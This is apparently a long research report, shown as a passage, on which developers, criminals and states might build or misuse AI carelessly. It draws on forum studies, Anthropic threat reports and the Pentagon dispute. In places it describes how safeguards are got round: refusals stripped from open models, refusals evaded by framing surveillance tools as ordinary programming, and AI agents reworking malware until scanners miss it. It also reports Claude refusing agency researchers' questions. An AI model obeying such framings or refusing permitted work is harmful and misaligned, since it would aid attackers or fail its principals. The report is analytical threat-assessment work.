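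These concessions allow for a lot of safety work. Nothing in Sutton's argument justifies skipping tests of whether a model helps terrorists. His hope that people will understand the minds they design is even a reason to study how current models work, because their developers understand them poorly.

Accelerationists disagree about whether AI should succeed humanity. Beff Jezos writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that he and some others consider themselves post-humanists. Andreessen wants 50 billion people or more, and says that technology combined with markets may be the most pro-human thing there is. He nevertheless puts Beff Jezos first in his list of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

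### Refusals are censorship

This position has a large following online but no manifesto as well known as Andreessen's. He comes close to it when he names "speech control and thought control" as enemies, although he doesn't mention AI models that refuse requests. Applied to AI, the argument would be that a model is a tool for thinking, and that a company that decides what adults may ask it has too much power over their thoughts.

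Mensch uses similar language for a different purpose. He has called ChatGPT and xAI's Grok potential "thought control instruments", and he wants Europe to build its own models so that a few American companies don't control what people read. A company could accept this argument for more AI companies and still make its models refuse to help with weapons.

The censorship argument is strongest for opinions, since a model that won't discuss a religion or criticise a government limits debate. The argument is much weaker when a model refuses to write a working attack on a hospital's network, because it is withholding labour rather than suppressing an opinion. The critics' best evidence is that refusals also hinder honest people, as the defenders at Hugging Face found when a commercial model wouldn't help them. That is a reason to make refusals more precise or to give trusted defenders wider access.

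Someone who wants a model that never refuses can still test the model before release. The results could show that it is harmless without refusals, or that its weights shouldn't be public.

### Which of them control a powerful model?

| Position | Prominent holders | Control of a model near the frontier | Safety work a holder could still accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk is unreal or far off | Mensch, LeCun | Mensch, through Mistral | Tests for hacking and other misuse |
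| Regulation is worse than the risk | Andreessen, beff, Sutton, LeCun | None clearly, though Mensch shares the worry about competition | Anything voluntary |
| Faster progress is a moral duty | Andreessen, beff | None | Work that causes little delay |
| AI should succeed humanity | Sutton, beff | None | Tests for misuse, and teaching AI good values |
| Refusals are censorship | Makers of "uncensored" models | Only altered copies of other developers' models | Tests and security |

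BetaKit reports that Sutton is a research scientist at Keen Technologies, which the programmer John Carmack founded. Keen is not among the twelve developers that Epoch AI found to have trained the largest models by mid-2025. Andreessen is an investor, not a developer, though his investments may give him influence over developers.

Mistral is on Epoch's list. Its chief executive, Mensch, says that its new model, Mistral Large 4, beats some of the leading Chinese models on certain tests after training with a fraction of the computing that some competitors used, according to ABC Color. His account of his own product isn't reliable evidence, but Mistral is probably among the 10 to 20 developers within about a year of the frontier. It has also just raised €3 billion, so it can't claim to lack money.

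Mensch's beliefs seem to affect at least one decision. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Mensch answered "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei*. The Future of Life Institute also found that Mistral's leaders had not set out a strategy for controlling very advanced AI, as one would expect if they think the danger is fictional.

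The missing tests for misuse are harder to explain by belief. Mensch hasn't argued that testing a model for hacking ability is wrong. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has accused his American rivals of "negligence" and called their safety debate a cover for it. That would be an odd complaint from someone who thought care was unnecessary. Mistral also promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework, then failed to do so. A company that objected to frameworks on principle could easily have refused to make that promise.

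Self-interest could explain much the same behaviour. TecnoAndroid notes that a general slowdown benefits the company in the lead and hurts those trying to catch up. Mensch has been fairly consistent. According to Fortune, he was already describing the industry's fascination with human-level AI as "very religious" in 2024. But Mistral was competing with the American companies then too, so this doesn't show that he would hold the view if it cost him money.

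On this evidence, Mistral seems to oppose, on principle, both slowing down and preparing for loss of control, but its failure to test for misuse looks like negligence. The missing tests are probably more dangerous than the missing preparation, because Mistral publishes its model weights. If it needs a single label, "negligent" fits best, followed by "principled opponent".

Other companies' conduct fits their leaders' beliefs even less well. Meta published a safety framework while LeCun, who is contemptuous of the idea of existential risk, was its chief AI scientist, though he didn't run the company. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported an AI safety bill in California, but the Future of Life Institute found no sign that xAI was still engaging with the risk of human extinction. It also found that what xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do commercially and in debates about legislation doesn't match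 their leaders' reassuring statements. Three or four companies are too few to prove much, but a leader's stated belief appears to be a poor guide to whether a company tests its models.

### How common are these views among researchers?

The best available survey is old and has no questions about the five positions. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least part of it.

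Of these, 68 per cent said that AI safety, which the survey defined broadly, should have a higher priority than it did. Some of the other 32 per cent may have thought the existing priority was about right, so they can't all be counted as opponents. The researchers also rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was over the next ten years "for tech companies and governments to carefully manage" various problems. They gave almost every problem an average of about 2.5, and preventing the failure of critical AI systems was among their top five.

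They also favoured complete openness less than the debate over open weights might suggest. While 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model. Fifty-nine per cent supported review before publication for "work that has some chance of adverse impact".

These answers suggest that principled opposition to safety was a minority view, but they have serious limits. People who care about governance may have been more likely to reply. Someone worried only about self-driving cars could have agreed that safety deserved more attention. The survey predates ChatGPT and the current arguments over pausing, so opinions may have shifted either way.

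No survey appears to measure how common the five positions are among developers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published papers, some of whom worked in industry, but a researcher may have no say in whether a model is launched.

### Few developers, wider influence

Therefore, between zero and two developers near the frontier reject AI safety on principle, depending on how one counts Mistral. The number could be higher if others, such as DeepSeek, reject it without saying so.

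There are more such people among the adapters. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models altered to no longer refuse requests. If there are 5,000, and each maker published 5 to 20 of them, as assumed earlier for adapters in general, then 250 to 1,000 people made them. Not all of these people object to refusals on principle. Some may have wanted help with a violent novel or been curious whether the method worked. The original models' safeguards are usually easy to remove, so an attacker can often do it without these people's help.

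The arguments probably matter more than the developers who believe them, because people who train no models can help defeat or weaken a law that would have applied to every large developer. In the dispute over the FRONTIER Act, thezvi describes opponents who say such bills would kill open-source AI, and who don't change their minds when told that a bill in practice puts no restrictions on open models. He is a committed supporter of regulation and may be unfair to them. It is also hard to say how much of the opposition comes from principle, because commercial interests often lead to the same position. He attributes some of Nvidia's support for open models, for example, to its business selling AI chips.

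Negligent developers can also use these arguments as an excuse. A manager who wants to cut testing from six weeks to three days because a competitor has announced a launch date may find it easier to say that safety work leads to deaths than to give the real reason. Nobody has measured how often this happens. A company's internal messages would be better evidence of it than its leaders' speeches.

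## Do criminals develop AI, or use what others have built?

Almost all criminals who use AI use models that other people have built. Far fewer modify a model, for example by training it to stop refusing requests. No public evidence shows that a criminal group has trained a model near the frontier. Only those who modify or train a model count as developers and belong to the careless tail.

### What criminals tell each other

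The best independent evidence comes from online forums where people trade stolen data, hacking tools and advice on fraud. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge archive of these forums for AI-related terms and collected 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of them read over 20,000 more.

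They concluded that essentially nobody in this underground has the money or knowledge to develop a frontier model. Most forum users who wanted AI turned to mainstream products. AI helped most with schemes that earn very little per victim or customer, such as filling websites with text to attract advertising, running fake social media accounts and chatting with targets of romance scams. It saved skilled programmers some time but helped beginners little, because the forums already offered ready-made attack programs that were easier to use than AI-written code that beginners couldn't repair.

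Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to July 2026. From January, many forum users adopted Claude for programming, as legitimate programmers did, but mostly for routine code. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Users also often announced a finished AI-built project and then complained that it earned nothing.

The study doesn't cover organised crime groups or government hackers, and people who make real money with AI have a good reason not to post about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a working method would bring customers and status to whoever invented it, so more people would be boasting if AI had given them new skills. This argument is convincing for people who sell tools, but less so for a thief who has nothing to sell to other criminals.

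### "Criminal" models are mostly repackaged

Some sellers advertise AI models made for crime. *Malla* (2024), a study of these services, found 25 listings on nine underground markets and forums between April and October 2023. WormGPT cost €109 a month, WolfGPT cost $150 and Evil-GPT cost $10. Whenever the researchers could identify the model behind a service, it was an existing one.

One seller eventually admitted this in a forum post, which Hughes and colleagues reproduce with altered wording. He called his product "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said it ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model. He complained that journalists had made it sound far more dangerous than it was.

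The sellers of a newer product, Xanthorox, similarly advertised it as a custom AI tool that could produce malware and phishing messages automatically. Google's threat researchers found that it combined Gemini and other commercial models with open-source software, according to @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026).

Forum interest in such products has declined since early 2024. Users now mostly share ways to get around mainstream models' refusals, and complain that these methods usually stop working within days. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise very sceptical of AI companies' claims, take this as good evidence that safeguards slow beginners down.

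The clearest case of criminals modifying models is in communities that trade in child abuse images. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that these communities retrain image models to get round restrictions. A home computer is enough for this. People who do it are fully criminal developers, and they cause terrible harm to their victims, but image models don't help anyone attack infrastructure such as a power grid.

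### The 832 banned accounts

An AI provider's records show what criminals do with AI, rather than what they say about it on forums. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations. An account can appear in several rows of the table.

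| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising malicious files or information | 65% |
| Collecting data from victims' computers | 56% |
| Weakening victims' defences | 55% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most accounts therefore used Claude to prepare attacks, and relatively few to direct one inside a victim's network. Those few tended to be the most worrying. Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The 54 accounts in the last row averaged 56, compared with 47 for the whole group.

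The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also adds its three parts instead of multiplying them, so an account can score fairly high without having attacked anyone. The increase suggests people were asking for more dangerous help, but it doesn't show that more attacks succeeded.

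Guru and colleagues chose these 832 accounts because the records were detailed enough to classify, so the percentages may not hold for the other accounts Anthropic banned. The highest score went to a suspected state-sponsored spying campaign, so not all the users were ordinary criminals. The study also can't show how many criminals run their own models, because those who do don't need a Claude account.

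### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several hacking groups that it suspects are affiliates. The groups seem to have worked separately with their own tools, but they all used Claude for much of the work.

One affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for login details that programmers had left inside them, and ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, a hacker went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

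One victim, a technology provider, lost over a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. Another was an airline whose compromised systems held tens of millions of passenger records. After attacking an energy company, the hackers claimed they could control electric-car chargers in its customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't confirm that claim, and people demanding a ransom have a reason to exaggerate.

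The affiliates also stole their victims' API keys for AI services. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief can sell a stolen key, or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and make the activity look like the owner's.

Other criminals in the report didn't train a language model either. A Russian-speaking hacker who used to rob hotel booking and financial technology platforms attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. He tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. A Chinese app studio ran over 20 deceptive dating apps, on which more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies.

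### Why training a model doesn't pay

The Russian-speaking hacker hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one theft. Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, cost perhaps $30 million. A gang would need 12 to 20 successful thefts of that size to pay for the same training run, and the resulting model would be two years out of date. The gang would also need expert staff and a large amount of computing power, which the police might notice.

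The table compares this with the alternatives. The cost of fine-tuning is an assumption, as before.

| Option | Rough cost | Main drawback for the criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $30 million | Needs experts, and the model is already old |
| Fine-tune an open-weight model | $1,000 plus running costs | About half a year behind the frontier |
| Run an open-weight model unchanged | Running costs only | Same lag, and may refuse some requests |
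| Subscribe to a "criminal" model | €109 a month for WormGPT in 2023 | Probably a repackaged model, or a fraud |
| Use stolen access | Almost nothing | The provider can cut it off |

Running costs are modest by comparison. If a powerful enough server costs $20 an hour to rent, three weeks of continuous use costs about $10,000. A stolen key is still attractive, since it costs nothing and may give access to a better model. Criminals can also open paid accounts under false names. @IT's *未知の脆弱性をAIが暴き出す Googleが警告する「完全自律型サイバー攻撃時代」の幕開け* reports Google's finding that attackers have automated this and run many accounts at once on an "industrial scale".

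Cheaper training wouldn't change the calculation much. If the cost fell from $30 million to about $2.7 million, roughly what one large theft might bring in, the gang would still save $2.7 million by downloading a free model. Training would make sense only if good open-weight models stopped appearing, or if developers found protections that fine-tuning couldn't remove. Even then, criminals could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

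Criminals are much more likely to move from stolen access to downloaded models. Forum users complained that open models were slower, less useful and demanding to run, but those complaints are partly out of date now that the best open models are about six months behind the frontier. Anthropic can already require suspicious users to prove their identity. If the other leading companies do the same and close more stolen accounts, a larger share of criminals will probably turn to models such as GLM-5.3, which they can keep using despite any ban.

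If a negligent company publishes a capable model that refuses very little, a gang does not need to train its own model or remove the refusals from an existing one.

### Has AI closed the gap between lone criminals and states?

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* opens with the report's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". According to the report, AI has collapsed the difference in labour and tools that used to separate state operations from individuals, and the main remaining difference is intent.

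The strongest evidence for this is the case of a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons. Working alone with stolen API keys, the hacktivist attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a website for looking up people linked to one political movement. A few years ago this would probably have taken a team.

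In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had probably used AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that a program's makers don't yet know about. Google says it stopped the mass attack they were planning (The Decoder, *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack*). This is an important exception to the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, which found no credible account of anyone using AI to find new flaws. Google found no evidence that the criminals had used Gemini (Techzine, *Google: AI likely aided attackers to develop a zero-day*), so they presumably used a model that Google couldn't monitor.

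But these attackers weren't beginners. The hacktivist exploited an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the Russian-speaking hacker already had a record of successful thefts. Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that the main change was the cost of labour. This fits the forum study quite well. AI seems to let one competent criminal do the work of a team, while beginners still struggle to know what to ask for and how to fix what goes wrong.

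Guru and colleagues offer some evidence that skill matters less than it did. Among the 832 accounts they studied, a user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But the score measures how worrying an account's activity was, so we can't tell from it whether unskilled users succeeded as often as skilled ones.

States have the same tools. The state-linked hackers in Anthropic's report used AI to work faster, so the gap between states and criminals could persist even as criminals improve. A chatbot also can't give criminals a government's ability to recruit insiders, wait years for a result and protect its hackers from arrest.

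The choice of cases makes the claim harder to judge. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they will make criminals look more capable than they usually are. Companies that sell security products also have an interest in alarming their customers. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) says that bad actors are "shifting to autonomous attacks" while promoting Google's own AI defence service.

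Providers could also be underestimating the problem, because each sees only its own platform. Broader statistics help a little. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit software flaws, but a faster pace doesn't show who is responsible. A better test would be whether lone beginners carry out a growing share of serious break-ins.

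### The few who want mass harm

Nearly all the criminals described so far want money, and they need a working society to get it. A stolen payment card is worthless if the banks have collapsed, and a company can't pay a ransom if it no longer exists. In 2021, after a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, the gang responsible announced it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society.

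This gives profit-seekers a reason to avoid a catastrophe, but they may still cause one by accident. The pipeline closed for several days anyway. A thief who lets AI agents attack dozens of companies at once may not know which of them runs a hospital's systems, and could do far more damage than he intended.

A very small number of people do want such damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people and groups who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He argues that any large enough population will include some such people, so a technology that made mass destruction easy would be extremely dangerous even if almost everyone were decent.

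Suppose, using invented shares, that one person in 10 million belongs to this group, or 800 people in a world of 8 billion. If one in 10,000 of them could carry out an attack, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.08, so there would probably be none. If AI raised that share to one in 100, the expected number would be eight. AI could therefore greatly increase the danger without making anyone more malicious.

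Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the best-known example. It had thousands of followers, large sums of money and trained scientists. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. The cult had also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but none of its biological attacks is known to have harmed anyone. It had the will and the money, so the main obstacle seems to have been a lack of skill.

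Attacks with biological agents have been rare. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, found 33 in a global database of terrorism from 1970 to 2019, with nine deaths and 806 injuries. One attack caused 751 of the injuries, when a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella in 1984 to influence a local election. The deadliest was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army biodefence scientist, who died before he could stand trial.

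Neither of these two attackers seems to have been trying to kill as many people as possible, but Aum was. Al-Qaeda started an anthrax programme before 2001 but isn't known to have produced a weapon. So there appear to have been only a handful of serious attempts at biological mass killing in fifty years. The database leaves out plots the police stopped early or never discovered, so the true number is probably higher.

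This record suggests that few people want to cause mass death, but it is less reassuring about what would happen if they had better help, because nearly all of it dates from before capable AI models. Even if a model explained the procedure, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and would have to avoid being caught.

Anthropic reports five biological cases and doesn't claim that any of the researchers meant harm. They were working scientists, and several had links to state programmes. People in the apocalyptic residual could be using other models or hiding their purpose, or there may be very few of them. No company in the AI Safety Index has run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, so nobody can say with much confidence whether a current model would have made up for the skills Aum's scientists lacked.

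## Which state programmes have aims that override safety?

A government can legally hire the scientists that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Few governments want a catastrophe, and much of their AI work is harmless. A state programme counts as careless only if speed, secrecy, repression or attack takes priority over testing and control, whichever country runs it.

Control includes limits on what people may do with a system, as well as its operators' ability to stop it. Anthropic describes a consultant, probably working for Mali's state intelligence service, who used Claude to build a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain records, but the consultant had Claude remove that requirement from the part of the platform that writes a file on the owner of any phone number. The case belongs here even if the platform works as its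 designers intended, because the consultant put surveillance ahead of a legal control.

The useful evidence of whether a state programme puts other aims above safety comes from decisions where the two conflict, such as whether to delay a deployment for a test. Outsiders seldom see those decisions, so they mostly have to rely on what governments write down and try to buy. Secrecy and weapons work aren't enough to show that an army puts other aims first, since a navy that spends four years secretly testing a torpedo's guidance software is being careful.

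### The American strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo on 9 January. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend.

Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers", alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. The earlier cost estimate for a basic set of dangerous-capability tests was based on three months of specialists' work, so the department would have to rely largely on whatever testing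 the supplier had already done.

The memo starts seven projects and gives each six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons within hours.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", and the field experiments he wants are a form of testing. The department could also drop a slow approval procedure and still run the test behind it.

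But he was blunter in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying that the department now treats such barriers, including test and evaluation, as "operational risks" and is "blowing up" all of them. The memo also names two primary criteria for buying models, fast delivery and "objectivity", and neither concerns what happens when a model goes wrong.

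The written strategy puts speed ahead of testing about as plainly as a government is likely to, but there is much less public evidence of what the projects do. If Agent Network's staff adapt a model and send it into the field before testing is finished, to meet a deadline, that project is a clear case of aims overriding safety. A payroll assistant built under the same memo probably isn't. It therefore makes more sense to label projects than whole departments, let alone countries.

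### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memo also gives officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, whose models the military was already using, wouldn't agree to this. In February 2026 it rejected Hegseth's request to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

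On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label lets the department bar Claude from its contractors' military work as well as its own.

Two courts then reached different conclusions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

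In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this designation covers "any person", while the law behind the first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a system. So the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was hostile. The appeals judges thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, whereas Lin found that he wanted to make an example of it.

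Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

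The Pentagon has a respectable argument. It told the judges that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. It feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. Even so, a commander who can't be sure a tool will work has a safety problem. It's also reasonable to think an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide how an army fights.

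Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a broader objection on CNBC. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which makes Claude useless to companies that make weapons. Anthropic's general usage policy does forbid weapons development, though most accounts of the failed talks mention only the two narrower limits. The same article relays CNBC's report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

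The dispute was about who sets limits on use, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon skips tests. It matters here mainly because of its effect on other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any American company whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller company that saw this might quietly drop a safeguard it would otherwise have kept.

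### What China's army has tried to buy

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that China's People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Many sound harmless, such as those for systems that forecast fog at sea or translate documents. Others concern attack, including requests for help picking out submarines in sonar data and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

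Some requests look like preparation for repression. One was for portable systems to make deepfakes (convincing fake videos and recordings) for use in Tibet. Another was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, although those people may have been the army's own staff. One buyer wanted enough storage for five million faces.

Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, though it could also suggest haste. Hegseth's seven projects also had six months to produce something, so a short deadline can't count as recklessness only when the programme is Chinese.

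These documents have serious limits as evidence. They leave out everything classified, and they don't show whether the army used what it asked for. They are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues don't cite them individually, so other researchers would have trouble checking them. They also describe what the army wanted to buy, and give little idea of how carefully anyone would test it.

China also has no single programme to judge. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one of 2,857 AI-related contracts from the army, and 78 per cent of them had won only one. State-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the army lead the list, but some of the others may be ordinary software firms on their first military job.

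China's civilian authorities take several of the dangers seriously. On 15 September 2025 a national standards committee adopted the second version of an AI Safety Governance Framework (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*). Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in the framework about loss of control and abuse of open models. Their article for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describes the framework's warning about knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement of that problem.

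But the framework isn't binding law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's internet regulator has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules and relies on yearly updates to the framework instead. A civilian standards committee is also unlikely to have much say over what the army buys.

If anyone built the Tibetan deepfake systems, they seem to belong to this kind because of their purpose. The submarine detectors can't be classified without knowing how the army tests them. The public evidence that speed takes priority over testing is stronger for the United States, while the evidence of repression is much stronger for China. These differences may partly reflect what each government chooses to publish.

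### Russia, Iran and North Korea

For these three countries, the public evidence is nearly all about using models, with very little about training or modifying them.

| Country | Use of other people's models | Development of models |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Espionage and state propaganda | A freelance drone team trained an image classifier and claimed state funding |
| Iran | Surveillance software and naval reconnaissance | Little public evidence |
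| North Korea | Workers with false identities in remote jobs | Little public evidence |

The most sophisticated case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so they could send malware to guests, and took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

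The group used AI to keep its malicious software hidden. Normally, when a security company identifies and blocks malicious software, the attackers have to spend time and money writing a new version. In this case, AI agents checked whether security products detected the software and, if so, altered it, rebuilt it and checked again until none did. People chose the targets and refined the instructions. Anthropic concludes that skilled attackers could now, at least in theory, get round a new defence faster than defenders can produce it.

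The Iranian cases mostly involve surveillance of Iranians. Two linked units, which Anthropic ties to paramilitary and domestic security agencies, ran 16 accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. The other built a browser extension that looked like a tool for prayer times but harvested the identities of social media users. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but it wrote much of the software when the units presented the work as ordinary programming. In a separate case, a user with links to Iran compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public data.

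Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. These jobs bring the North Korean government money, but they are not evidence of whether it can train a capable model.

The Russian drone team is the closest of these to a developer. Its members trained a system to recognise targets using Ukrainian combat footage, and designed a small language model to run on each drone. The drones could select a target, including a person, and order a detonation with no human involved. The team tested this in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers and couldn't verify their claim that the defence ministry had paid them. If the claim is true, the state funded a weapon designed to operate without human control.

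Epoch AI identified twelve developers that had trained the largest models by mid-2025, and none is from Russia, Iran or North Korea. It could have missed a secret project, but the simplest explanation is that these states, like most criminals, depend on models others have built.

Anthropic's cases can't show which states misuse AI most. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so any use there breaks its rules, whereas American agencies were customers. It can also see only how its own platform is used. But Anthropic isn't the only source of evidence for the general pattern. Bengio and colleagues report that security analyses by several AI companies have found state-associated groups using AI in cyber operations.

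Banning accounts also stops working once a state runs its own copy of a model. The Malian platform used local models, and Anthropic admits that closing the consultant's account didn't affect the platform. A Chinese researcher with links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The software's default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher had connected it to a model on an internal network, where no American company could monitor the model or switch it off.

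### Biological research and the Soviet precedent

Anthropic's five biological cases show how hard it can be to tell what a state programme is for. The researchers worked on viruses, venoms and toxins in countries Anthropic doesn't name. In one case, Claude's safeguards blocked a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, and a military research institute was going to do the experiments. Such work can also lead to vaccines.

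In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Anthropic told The New York Times it couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the cases before publication, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", but the published evidence doesn't support that. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

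The case of the mosquito-borne virus shows how a careless developer elsewhere can matter to a state programme. The researchers reached Claude through a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's operator eventually routed biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

Researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme may not have known its purpose, so asking them might not have revealed it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. It then expanded its programme behind an apparently civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Thousands of researchers worked there, and estimates for the whole programme, including its military and agricultural branches, run as high as 60,000 people. Most of the Biopreparat researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken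 Alibek, a deputy director who defected in 1992, said that some scientists learned the real purpose only when their superiors promoted them into an inner circle.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could have contradicted the Soviet account, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty on an enormous scale for about two decades.

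The large data centre needed to train a frontier model is hard to hide, because it uses a lot of electricity and is visible from space. But the same building can switch from serving hospitals to serving a missile programme within a day, with no change visible from outside. Adapting an open-weight model takes so little equipment that inspectors might never find it.

### What states can do that others can't

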